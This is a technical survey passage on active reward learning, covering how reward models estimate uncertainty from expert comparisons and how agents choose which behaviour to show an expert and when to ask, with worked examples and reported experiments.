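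For a weighted sum of features, the calculation fits on half a page. Each comparison with feature difference $x$ and predicted probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ to the Hessian, so a comparison the function already predicts confidently adds almost nothing. The earlier car example with four comparisons, one of them a mistake, had its best fit at weights of 0.84 for ten metres of progress and −1.26 for a second of tailgating. There the Hessian and its inverse are

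$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.62 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.85 & -2.77 \\ -2.77 & 6.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard deviations of the weights are the square roots of the diagonal of $H^{-1}$, 1.4 and 2.5, so four answers are too few to determine the sign of either weight. The uncertainty of the predicted reward gap between two clips is $\sqrt{x^\top H^{-1} x}$, where $x$ is the difference between their features. If the clips differ only by a second of tailgating, the uncertainty is 2.5. If the tailgating clip also covers ten metres more, the uncertainty falls to 1.6, because the expert has already judged similar trade-offs.

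The Hessian's size is the square of the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Computing it also takes a full pass over a growing set of answers. Cercola and colleagues therefore apply the method only to the last layer of a language reward model, about 512 parameters, and keep the earlier layers fixed. This greatly reduces the computation but ignores uncertainty about whether the earlier layers extract the right features. The approximation also covers only the area around one solution, so it misses any very different set of parameters that explains the answers just as well.

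Their small reward model predicted 59.7% of new comparisons correctly when trained on 1,400 comparisons chosen by a rule based on this posterior, against 56.1% with randomly chosen ones. The evidence is thin, because another reward model labelled the comparisons instead of people and the averages come from three runs. Versions of the rule that gave no weight to the variance of the predictions did almost as well, at 59.3%.

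### Kalman filtering in a small subspace

All these methods for neural networks normally retrain on the whole list of answers after each new one. Zhou and Biyik avoid this with a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Their filter tracks the parameters of the reward function and treats each of the expert's answers as a measurement.

A filter over all parameters would need a covariance matrix as large as the Hessian. Zhou and Biyik rely on earlier findings that networks have far more parameters than they need, so good solutions can be found within a much smaller space. They first train the network on eight answers and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, extracts the 200 main directions in which the parameters moved. From then on, the parameters are

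$$\theta = \theta_* + A z,$$

where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, the columns of $A$ are the directions, and only the 200 numbers in $z$ can change. The algorithm describes its knowledge of $z$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

When a new comparison arrives, the algorithm computes the predicted probability $\hat p$ that the expert picks the first clip, and the gradient $g$ of that probability with respect to $z$. With $y = 1$ if the expert picks the first clip and $y = 0$ otherwise, it updates

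$$S = g^\top \Sigma g + V, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\Sigma g}{S}\,(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - \frac{\Sigma g\, g^\top \Sigma}{S},$$

where $V$ is the assumed variance of the noise. Zhou and Biyik set both $V$ and the starting variance to 0.07. Take a single parameter with mean 0, a prediction of 50% and a gradient of 1. If the expert picks the first clip, the mean moves to 0.25 and the variance halves to 0.035. The algorithm can then forget the answer.

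The gradient shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident, so confident errors are hard to correct. If the same parameter had led to a 99% prediction for one clip and the expert had picked the other, the gradient would be 0.04 and the mean would move by only 0.04. In ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss, such an answer would produce nearly the largest possible update.

Zhou and Biyik tested the filter on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. A synthetic oracle that made some mistakes answered 60 queries. The filter took 12 minutes per run on average, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation over the whole network and 780 for a method that samples the parameters of the last layer. An ensemble of five took roughly five times as long as the filter. In a separate test with three runs, the filter with five sampled functions gave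 the correct answer a typical probability of 0.80. An ensemble of five separately trained networks reached 0.60 and one of 100 reached 0.73, while dropout with five versions did worse than chance.

The filter predicted new answers better than the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, but not significantly better than sampling the last layer. Its performance depended heavily on the noise settings. With a large starting variance and a small $V$, it overfitted after a few queries, and with the opposite settings it barely learned. None of the methods did well on judgements from a crowd of real people. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the judges had different preferences, which a normal distribution, with its single peak, cannot represent. They also leave open whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

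### Networks that agree and are wrong

Members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture and learn from overlapping answers, so they can all make the same mistake, which their disagreement will not reveal. For example, a random resample of Tien and colleagues' reaching data would normally still contain the correlation between joint speed and success, so every member would probably predict a high reward for the spinning arm. The members may disagree about how high, but subtracting the standard deviation of their predictions from the predicted reward will not help if it is small compared with the shared error.

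Gleave and Irving measured how well disagreement among copies of a language model tracks error. They made several copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new random last layer, and trained all the parameters on resampled human comparisons of summaries. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, meaning the predicted probabilities matched how often people agreed.

To test an ensemble's disagreement separately, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability of each answer, which human data do not provide. They trained another model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the truth, and used it to label the ensemble's data. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. Adding members and using larger models raised it only modestly. Gleave and Irving suspect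 that the members were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model. If so, developers face a trade-off, because staying close to that model also lets the members learn from so few comparisons. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately.

An algorithm can also estimate uncertainty from how unfamiliar the behaviour is, without using the networks' predictions. The simplest way is to count how often each state has appeared in judged trajectories. If the errors in $n$ judgements are independent, the error of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a rarely judged state counts as uncertain. The exact same state seldom recurs in continuous environments, so the algorithm has to group similar states or measure the distance to the nearest judged state.

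*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), in which an evaluator judges whether the agent's behaviour is safe, used novelty to decide which trajectories to show. This worked better than choosing them at random or by the entropy of the predicted safety labels. The entropy of a single model's prediction also includes noise, so the experiment does not show that novelty would work better than ensemble disagreement. Novelty also treats every unfamiliar state alike, so a car driving under an unusual sky may count as highly uncertain even though the sky has no bearing on the reward.

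### Comparing the methods on language models

A model's stated uncertainty should match how often its predictions turn out wrong. To check this, researchers sort the predicted probabilities into bins and compute the *expected calibration error*, the average difference between the predicted probability and the share of human answers that agree with the prediction. If a model gives 80% to a group of comparisons and people agree in 70% of them, the error for that group is 0.10. A low error doesn't show that the predictions are informative, because a model that predicts 50% for everything can have an error of zero. Similarly, lower and upper bounds on the probability are uninformative if they are always 0 and 1, even though they are never violated.

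*RewardUQ* therefore combines calibration with a test of whether confidence is justified. It calls a prediction confident if the intervals $\bar r \pm \beta u$ of the two replies don't overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}.$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 40 of those and about 2 of its 20 errors. Its score is 0.42. A second model with the same accuracy, confident about 70 correct answers and 15 errors, also scores 0.42. A designer who wants to avoid exploitable errors would much prefer the first model, so ranking models by this score does not suit every purpose. *RewardUQ* acknowledges such trade-offs.

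The study compared four methods:

- 20 small heads on a frozen language model
- 8 sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights throughout the model
- 20 random dropout versions of a model trained with DPO
- a single linear head with a Laplace approximation

The underlying models were Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and the dropout method need more computation, so *RewardUQ* tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. It used three training sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and evaluated the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

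No method was best in every setting, and the model's size and starting point mattered most. The linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the 20 small heads beat it on one of the training sets. Both leave the language model frozen, and they did much better when it was already a reward model. On a general-purpose model they fell behind the adapters and dropout, which can change the features the model extracts. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general-purpose models, could have done better with a different starting point. Part of the advantage of starting from a reward model may come from the 26 million extra comparisons, which a developer with a new task would not have.

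The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the corresponding error of the bounds below 0.04, except that the bound error rose sharply for the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. These figures are somewhat optimistic because *RewardUQ* selected the training settings using limits on both errors. The score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Confident errors decreased more slowly than confident correct predictions increased.

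*RewardUQ* did not train any policies on these rewards. All its comparisons came from fixed sets, so its results don't show how reliable the uncertainty estimates would be once training pushes a policy toward replies that the reward model overrates.

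## Which behaviour to show the expert, and when to ask

An agent that can measure its uncertainty about the reward can use that uncertainty to choose queries. It scores each possible query with an acquisition function and sends the expert the highest-scoring one. The simplest acquisition function is the uncertainty itself. Suppose a car can take three routes. The fitted reward function gives the first a return of 10 with no uncertainty, the second 9 with a standard deviation of 2, and the third 2 with a standard deviation of 3. The agent would ask about the third route, because its return is the most uncertain.

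But the third route is very unlikely to be the best. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it has a 0.4% chance of returning more than 10, compared with 31% for the second route. Learning the second route's exact return would raise the return of the car's final choice by 0.40 points on average, because the car would switch whenever the second route turned out better than the first. Learning the third route's return would add only 0.004 points.

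### Information Directed Reward Learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) introduces an acquisition function for choosing queries that help distinguish between the policies that might be best. In one example, a robot collects food for a person and must learn how much the person likes each of four items. The robot can take only four steps, so just two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method for learning the whole reward function equally well would ask about all four.

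The algorithm, IDRL for short, repeats four steps:

1. It draws several reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. It picks the query whose answer should give the most information about that difference.
4. It updates the reward function with the expert's answer.

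With $\hat G(\pi)$ for the uncertain return of policy $\pi$, $H$ for entropy and $I$ for mutual information, the second and third steps are

$$\pi_1,\pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\, y \mid q\big).$$

If all three of the car's routes were candidates, the second step would pick the second and third, whose difference has a standard deviation of 3.6, and the car would probably ask about the third route again. The first step usually prevents this, because the third route is best under only about three in a thousand sampled reward functions and so rarely becomes a candidate.

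The third step avoids a different kind of wasted question, one about a reward that cannot affect the choice between the remaining policies. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards of all states, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. If two policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels out of the difference between their expected returns. For example, if both of a car's remaining routes cross the same old bridge, asking about the bridge cannot help the car choose between them, even if the bridge's reward is extremely uncertain.

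A more direct approach would be to ask the question that gives the most information about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues rejected this approach because no program can track a probability for every possible policy. The approach would also use questions to distinguish policies with nearly the same return.

They tested IDRL on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A synthetic oracle rated clips with numbers instead of comparing them. After 20 ratings, the policies had these levels of regret:

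| How the algorithm chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, new candidates after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates trained only once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the starting point, then about clips further along the corridor as the robot learned to move. The other rules asked about the whole corridor from the beginning. IDRL's reward function was accurate where the choice of policy depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall.

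Runs with new candidates after every query took about 40 hours of computing time, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. In a small driving simulator, where the expert compared whole trajectories, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing the query with the most information about the reward.

For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues combined IDRL with a neural network and comparisons of short clips. Over eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 synthetic comparisons each, it learned good policies faster on average than random choice, but it did worse on a few tasks and took four times as long to run. Part of its advantage may come from having more clips to choose from, because it could also show behaviour from its candidate policies. Without those clips it usually did worse, though it did better on one task. None of these experiments involved people.

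### Other rules that aim at behaviour

Maximum regret, a rule by Wilde and colleagues from 2020, looks for two plausible reward functions where each one's best trajectory scores poorly under the other. As Ellis and colleagues describe it, the algorithm finds the best trajectory under each function and adds up the reward lost under each by following the other's best trajectory. It multiplies this loss by the probabilities of the two functions and shows the expert the pair of trajectories with the highest result. This works only if the program can quickly find the best trajectory for any reward function. IDRL also compares plausible best policies, but it can also ask the expert about a single state or a short clip if the difference between the policies depends on that.

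Daniel and colleagues, who built the grasping robot, proposed asking the question that would change the current policy most. Lindner and colleagues found that this took too much computation for their larger tasks, because the program has to recompute the policy for every answer the expert might give. In their small grid worlds it also led to worse policies than IDRL did, because a large change in policy is not necessarily an improvement.

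Ellis and colleagues let the designer define which differences between reward functions matter. Their rule picks the question whose answer should bring two reward functions drawn from the posterior into closest agreement. The designer can measure agreement by the human answers the two functions predict, by how they rank trajectories, or by their EPIC distance. In the earlier tailgating example, the rule can skip a question that only separates a penalty of 17 metres from one of 19, if the car never faces a gain between 17 and 19 metres.

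The trajectories used to measure agreement can come from the environment where the agent will work, even if the expert judges clips from a simulator. IDRL lacks this option, and Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may not be best for learning a reward function that carries over to new environments. The largest improvement over the information rule that Ellis and colleagues report for learning rewards for a new domain is 85%.

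### Cutting down the set of reward functions

An older approach learns by elimination, with each correct answer ruling out the reward functions that predicted the opposite answer. The ideal question rules out half of the remaining functions whatever the expert says, so 20 ideal questions could reduce a million reward functions to one. Sadigh and colleagues applied this idea to driving in 2017, with a rule that searches for the two trajectories whose comparison should rule out the largest share of the remaining functions.

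When the expert can make mistakes, the algorithm cannot remove a function outright, so it multiplies the function's weight by the probability that the function gave to the expert's answer. For the two nearly identical clips of quiet driving in the earlier example, both reward functions give each answer a 50% chance, so either answer removes half the total weight without changing the odds between the functions. Either answer about the informative pair, with predictions of 90% and 10%, also removes half the total weight. The elimination rule therefore gives a useless question the same score as a useful one, which may be one reason why Lindner and colleagues found that the rule often got stuck.

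Mutual information does not have this flaw. It favours pairs where the expert would clearly prefer one option but the algorithm cannot yet predict which one. Lindner and colleagues cite Bıyık and colleagues, who argue that this makes the questions easier to answer as well as more informative. A question is "easy" in this sense if the response model predicts a confident answer, but a clip may still be too short or too dark for the expert to judge.

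Elimination has a second weakness. If the algorithm removes every reward function that contradicts an answer, one false answer permanently removes the true reward function. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this.

The method collects answers in batches, normally of ten. Each reward function gets one vote for every answer in the batch that it predicts correctly. The strict version keeps only functions with ten votes. The tolerant version has a setting $\gamma$, the largest share of false answers that the designer expects in a batch, and keeps every function with at least $\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor$ votes in a batch of $N$ answers. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and batches of ten, a function needs eight votes, so the true reward function is always kept if no batch contains more than two false answers.

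The method keeps a sample of 16 reward functions that have not yet been ruled out. It shows the expert a pair of clips only if the sample is split widely enough over which is better. With the usual settings, at least five functions must rank each clip above the other. Xie and colleagues prove that, when all answers are correct, the number of queries needed to reach an error rate $\epsilon$ on new comparisons grows roughly with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. This guarantee covers only the prediction of comparisons, and regret can still be high when the error rate is low.

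The experiments used six simulated tasks and a synthetic oracle that gave some false answers. On a walking task, where the true reward led to a score of 473, the method scored 459 with no false answers and 417 with 30% false answers. A version of PEBBLE's reward learning fell from 444 to 277 with the same increase in false answers. Here $\gamma$ equalled the actual error rate, which a designer would not know. In a further test with 20% false answers, setting $\gamma$ to 30% did little harm, but setting it to zero lowered performance considerably.

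The guarantee requires the limit to hold in every batch, which is more demanding than a limit on the average error rate. If an expert errs independently on 20% of answers, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than two errors, and the chance that ten batches in a row stay within the limit is only 2%. A higher $\gamma$ makes the limit more likely to hold but weakens each cut. A reward function whose predictions are random has a 0.1% chance of surviving a batch under the strict rule, which requires all ten votes, 5.5% when eight votes are enough, and 62% when five are enough.

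### When the hardest pair deserves most of the questions

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a fixed list of pairs of replies from a language model. The aim is to learn which reply is better in every pair. For each pair, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the gap in reward. An interval from 0.5 to 3.5 is wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the algorithm already knows which reply is better. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is narrow but leaves the preference open. Zhao and Jun therefore rank pairs by their *remaining uncertainty*, which is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

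$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = D - |\hat g|,$$

where $\hat g$ is the estimated gap and $D$ is the half-width of the interval. The first pair has a value of −0.5 and the second 0.3, so the algorithm asks about the second.

To show how many labels this can save, they construct an example with $d$ pairs, each depending on its own parameter. The true gap is 1 in every pair except the last, where the two replies are nearly tied and the gap is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule that always asks about the pair with the widest interval needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The new rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

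The expert's answers about a near tie are almost random. With a gap of 0.1, the expert picks the better reply 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 answers to separate this rate from 50% by two standard errors. With a gap of 1, the rate is 73.1% and 19 answers are enough. If 99 of 100 pairs have a gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1, the widest-interval rule needs about 160,000 questions to settle the last pair, because it spreads its questions almost evenly. A rule that stops asking about each pair once the preference is clear needs about 99 × 19 + 1,600, or roughly 3,500.

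The saving is this large because one pair is much harder than all the others and no pair gives information about any other. Zhao and Jun also prove a more general result for a second, more complicated algorithm. If the gaps in reward are bounded, the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Whether to collect so many answers about the near tie depends on what the reward function is for. An agent that picks the wrong reply from that pair loses only 0.1 points, so IDRL, which chooses queries about large, uncertain differences in return, would soon move on to other queries. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all replies, not just identify the best one. They leave open how a reward model that is better in this sense affects the language model trained on it.

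### Judging behaviour before it happens

To use any of these rules, we need behaviour to ask the expert about. If the clips come from the agent's own runs, the expert can judge a crash only after the car has crashed. Merker and colleagues point to evidence that filtering out dangerous behaviour also has a drawback, because reward functions trained only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people would reject.

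Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had the computer invent the behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on earlier trajectories. This model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and also estimates how realistic a trajectory is. The method then searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

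$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is the acquisition function, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. A user labels every step of the invented trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. These labels are verdicts with a third option.

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions in turn, each for a different purpose:

- High disagreement in an ensemble finds steps whose label the reward function cannot predict.
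- High predicted reward finds behaviour that the reward function may overrate.
- Low predicted reward supplies examples of unsafe states, which are otherwise rare in the data.
- Distance from all labelled trajectories adds variety, mainly early on, when the ensemble's disagreement is still unreliable.

In one experiment, a point had to move across a square to a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started close to the goal and far from the trap, so agents that learned from their own movements almost never entered the trap. In the test it started near the trap, and those agents ended up in it 75% of the time. The ReQueST agent never did, because the user, a synthetic oracle, had labelled invented positions inside the trap. Reddy and colleagues built the task to show this effect and ran each method three times.

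Reddy and colleagues also tested ReQueST on a racing game with images as states, where it again did better than the two methods that learned from real runs. The best value of $\lambda$ differed between the tasks. The method had to ignore realism completely to reach the trap in the square, but fully realistic trajectories worked best in the racing game. The researchers add that people may find unrealistic images hard to label, which was not a problem for their synthetic oracle.

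The approach can still be dangerous, because the model of the environment needs training data, and collecting them by random exploration may lead into unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the risk need not be repeated for each, and that developers could use safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead of random exploration.

### Questions about features that earlier teaching left open

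A robot often has some information about the reward before its first query. Merker and colleagues start with demonstrations in which a person attended to some features and neglected others. The ordinary approach treats everything learned from the demonstrations as equally reliable, so the robot uses its first queries to correct what it wrongly inferred about the neglected features.

Their October 2026 method sorts the features into three groups before the first query. For a robot carrying coffee, the demonstrations may have shown clearly how far to stay from a laptop but not from a person, and an apple on the table is irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the person, and assumes that the apple's weight in the reward function is close to zero. It then picks the query with the highest mutual information, as usual. Because nearly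 all the remaining uncertainty concerns the distance to the person, the robot selects trajectories that differ in that distance.

In simulations with one or two neglected features, this improved the reward of the robot's top-ranked trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four queries. The user study described earlier confirmed that the sorting helped, and it helped more when the robot also named the feature it was asking about.

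If the robot wrongly sorts a feature into the neglected group, it throws away good information and has to learn it again, which gave it a worse start in the simulations. Treating a relevant feature as irrelevant is probably more serious, because the robot becomes confident that the feature's weight is near zero and is then unlikely to ask about it when choosing questions by mutual information.

### When to ask

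An acquisition function ranks questions, but the agent must also decide whether to ask one. The simplest approach is to follow a schedule. Christiano and colleagues, for example, collected a fixed number of comparisons at a falling rate. Lindner and colleagues used a similar schedule for their larger tasks, with a rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps so far. At that rate, the expert answers as many questions between one and two million steps as between two and four million.

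An agent that asks on a schedule asks regardless of what it already knows. The grasping robot of Daniel and colleagues instead decided each time whether to ask, based on how uncertain it was. But as the three routes show, an answer isn't necessarily valuable just because uncertainty is high. A better test is whether the expected gain from an answer outweighs the effort of getting it.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, apply this test while the robot is already working. The robot has practised many versions of a task and has to find out which version the current user wants. At any step it can ask the user to choose between two actions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The standard formula for the expected gain from a question with possible answers $y$ is

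$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) \mid y\big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one. Overtaking is worth 10 points to an impatient passenger and −10 to a cautious one, and staying behind is worth 0 to both. If the car assigns equal probability to both types, each action has an expected value of 0. The car can ask which action the passenger prefers, and the passenger answers correctly 90% of the time. If the answer is overtaking, the expected value of overtaking rises to 8; otherwise the car stays behind, for a value of 0. The two answers are equally likely, so asking raises the expected value by 4 points. The car asks when this gain exceeds a threshold $c$, which acts as a penalty for asking.

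Myers and colleagues set $c$ by adjusting it until the robot asks roughly as many questions as they want, not by measuring it. They also calculate only one question ahead, assuming that the robot will ask nothing more during the run.

A study with 22 people and a simulated car compared this rule with asking at random times and with asking whenever the value of the best action was too uncertain. The expected-gain rule led to 8.2 questions on average and the uncertainty rule to 10.3. For participants who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from their preferred speed by 7.9% with the expected-gain rule, 14.7% with the uncertainty rule and 11.3% with random timing.

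The uncertainty rule also asked the same question at consecutive steps about 8.5 times on average, while the expected-gain rule never did. The car probably repeated a question because the answer had not reduced the uncertainty that triggered it. Participants rated the expected-gain rule clearly higher for asking at important moments, but its lead over the uncertainty rule on the other ratings was not statistically significant.

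Another approach, from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, is to ask the expert only about novel trajectories, which avoids having to estimate how much an answer is worth. As the agent settles into a routine, it reaches fewer unfamiliar states, so it asks questions less often without needing a schedule. But irrelevant novelty, such as an unusual sky, can keep triggering questions.

### A number of questions fixed in advance

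A designer may want to know before training how many answers will be enough. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2022) proves a bound on that number when the answers are noisy verdicts on single actions. The agent first explores the environment without any reward and records states and actions. The algorithm then chooses some of these for an expert to label as good or bad.

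A response function gives the probability that the expert calls an action good. To choose which actions to show the expert, the algorithm considers pairs of response functions that nearly agree on the actions already on its list, and adds the action on which such a pair can disagree most. This step does not use the expert's answers, so the algorithm can complete the list first and send it to the expert as a single batch.

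The number of labels for each time step of a run is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{D^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $D$ measures the complexity of the possible response functions. For functions based on a weighted sum of features, it grows at most in proportion to the number of features. The margin $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between 50% and the probability that the expert calls an action good. If the expert is right at least 80% of the time about every action, the margin is 0.3. If that figure drops to 60%, the margin is 0.1 and the bound is nine times as high.

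The bound on the number of expert answers does not depend on how close to optimal the policy has to be. Kong and Yang assume that the true reward of each action is either 1 or 0, so the fitted reward is exactly right for any action the algorithm classifies correctly. With enough labels, it classifies every recorded action correctly with high probability. A better policy may then require more exploration of the environment, but no more answers from the expert.

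These assumptions are strong, because the true response function must be among those the algorithm considers and the expert must be reliable about every action. If an action is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, the margin shrinks towards zero and the bound grows without limit. Near ties cause the same problem for Zhao and Jun, who have to assume that no pair is exactly tied.

### Stopping, and agents that are confidently wrong

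The rules differ in when they stop and in what happens when the reward function makes a serious error with high confidence.

| Rule | When the questions stop | If the agent is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Falling schedule | When the budget runs out | It still asks, but less and less often |
| Threshold on uncertainty or expected gain | When no question exceeds the threshold, though questions can resume in new situations | It does not ask |
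| Novelty | When the agent does nothing new | It asks only if the behaviour is unfamiliar |
| Confidence intervals, Zhao and Jun | When every interval excludes zero, or when the budget runs out | It does not return to the pair |
| Batch fixed in advance, Kong and Yang | After a calculated number | The choice of questions is unaffected, but no later answer corrects the error |
| ReQueST | When the user is satisfied with what the reward function has learned | It shows the user the overrated behaviour |

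The car behind the slower vehicle shows why the threshold fails. Suppose the passenger is impatient, but the car assigns a 95% probability to their being cautious. Even if the passenger chose overtaking, the car would raise its probability that they are impatient to only 32% and would stay behind. Because no answer could change its action, the car correctly calculates from its mistaken beliefs that asking has an expected gain of exactly zero, so it never asks.

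IDRL can fail in a similar way. If every reward function sampled from the posterior overrates driving on the pavement, as the fitted function did in the earlier example, every candidate policy drives there. Because the algorithm asks about differences between the candidates, it may never ask whether driving on the pavement is acceptable.

ReQueST's search for high predicted reward, by contrast, shows the user the trajectory that scores best, even if the reward function is confident about it, so the user sees the pavement drive before any car has driven there. When the reward function is right, such a query mostly confirms its prediction, and a rule that counts only information would score the query low. In the experiment with the trap, ReQueST's combination of four acquisition functions reduced the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward function wrongly classified as good. Reward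 functions trained on the agent's own movements had learned that continuing past the goal was good. However, the search can't find a danger that is missing from its model of the environment.

A user deciding when to stop ReQueST also sees evidence that the agent's own measures do not provide. Reddy and colleagues suggest checking whether the behaviour with the highest predicted reward is good, whether the behaviour with the lowest is bad, and whether the most uncertain cases are also difficult for a person. If the user finds the uncertain cases easy, the reward function can still improve.

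### Asking for a judgement or handing over control

A robot that is unsure what to do can also let the expert take over. Myers and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot temporarily hands control to a person when a situation looks risky or unfamiliar. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in and can do so even if the robot is confident, but this requires them to watch the robot all the time.

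Taking over from the robot requires more of the expert than judging a clip, which only involves recognising good behaviour and can be done later if the clip is recorded. An expert who takes over has to respond at once and perform the task, which can be very difficult with a robot arm that has many joints. However, a takeover gives the robot a complete example of what to do and may prevent an accident. It does not by itself show how bad the robot's own action would have been, or whether several other actions would have been just as good.

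The questions Myers and colleagues ask lie between the two. The user only has to choose between two actions, but must do so before the car acts. The method assumes that the user answers immediately, but in city traffic there may be no time to answer. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead which questions will become important, so that the user has longer to respond.

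## Whether uncertainty-driven queries save labels

Acquisition functions are meant to save the expert's time. If they work, an agent that uses one to choose its queries should learn a better policy than an agent that picks queries at random, given the same number of labels. Researchers have tested this on simulated robots, Atari games and language models since 2017, and their results conflict.

### What a fair comparison needs

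The two agents must receive the same number of labels, choose from the same pool of behaviour and ask on the same schedule. Otherwise a difference in results may come from the pool or the timing, as it partly did for IDRL, which could also show clips from its candidate policies. Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds, because results can vary more between seeds than between methods. The test should measure the policy's true return, since a reward function that predicts answers well can still train a bad policy.

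Choosing which comparisons to ask for takes computing time, and the best version of IDRL needed an extra day and a half of it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each judgement takes. Suppose a good selection rule saves a third of 700 comparisons. If the expert compares short clips at four seconds per pair, the rule saves about 16 minutes, which would not justify the extra computing. If the expert is a lawyer who needs 1.9 minutes per pair of documents, it saves more than seven hours, which might justify it.

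### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues made the first such test with deep networks. Their system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the expert those on which the predictions of its three networks varied most. They compared this with the same system picking pairs at random. A synthetic oracle gave 700 answers per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, and the results are averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement produced a worse agent than choosing them at random. The oracle never made a mistake, so confusing questions cannot explain this result. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and thought it would be better to rank queries by the expected value of the answer.

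Uncertainty-driven queries did better in a later benchmark, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which compared several query rules within PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per rule and simulated experts. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of a single network's prediction led to better policies than choosing them at random. A rule that spread the queries as widely as possible over the recorded states was no better than random choice, and it was slower. With the same total number of queries, asking more of them early or late brought no large gain over an even schedule in most environments.

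Lee and colleagues also used an oracle that declared a tie when two clips had similar returns. The uncertainty rules selected more tied pairs than the others but still produced better policies, so even ties can be informative. However, a person who finds the same two clips hard to tell apart may guess instead of declaring a tie.

Choosing queries by disagreement has since become a common default. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it in every experiment, on the grounds that it reliably gave the best policies among the rules in B-Pref. But B-Pref's comparison of rules covers only one robot, and the 2017 results varied by task.

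Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, argue that uncertainty alone is not enough. Their method chooses queries in three steps:

- It favours trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce, because better rewards for behaviour the agent no longer shows do little to improve its policy.
- Among those, it keeps the pairs on which the ensemble's predicted probabilities lie furthest apart.
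- It then groups similar pairs and asks about one from each group. Two pairs count as similar if the predicted difference in reward between their clips follows a similar course from step to step.

They tested it on seven simulated tasks, with five runs each and budgets of 200 to 10,000 queries. It did better than five published methods on most tasks and slightly worse than one of them on a running task. On a door-opening task, it reached about the same final success rate as the others but needed only about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost their whole budget.

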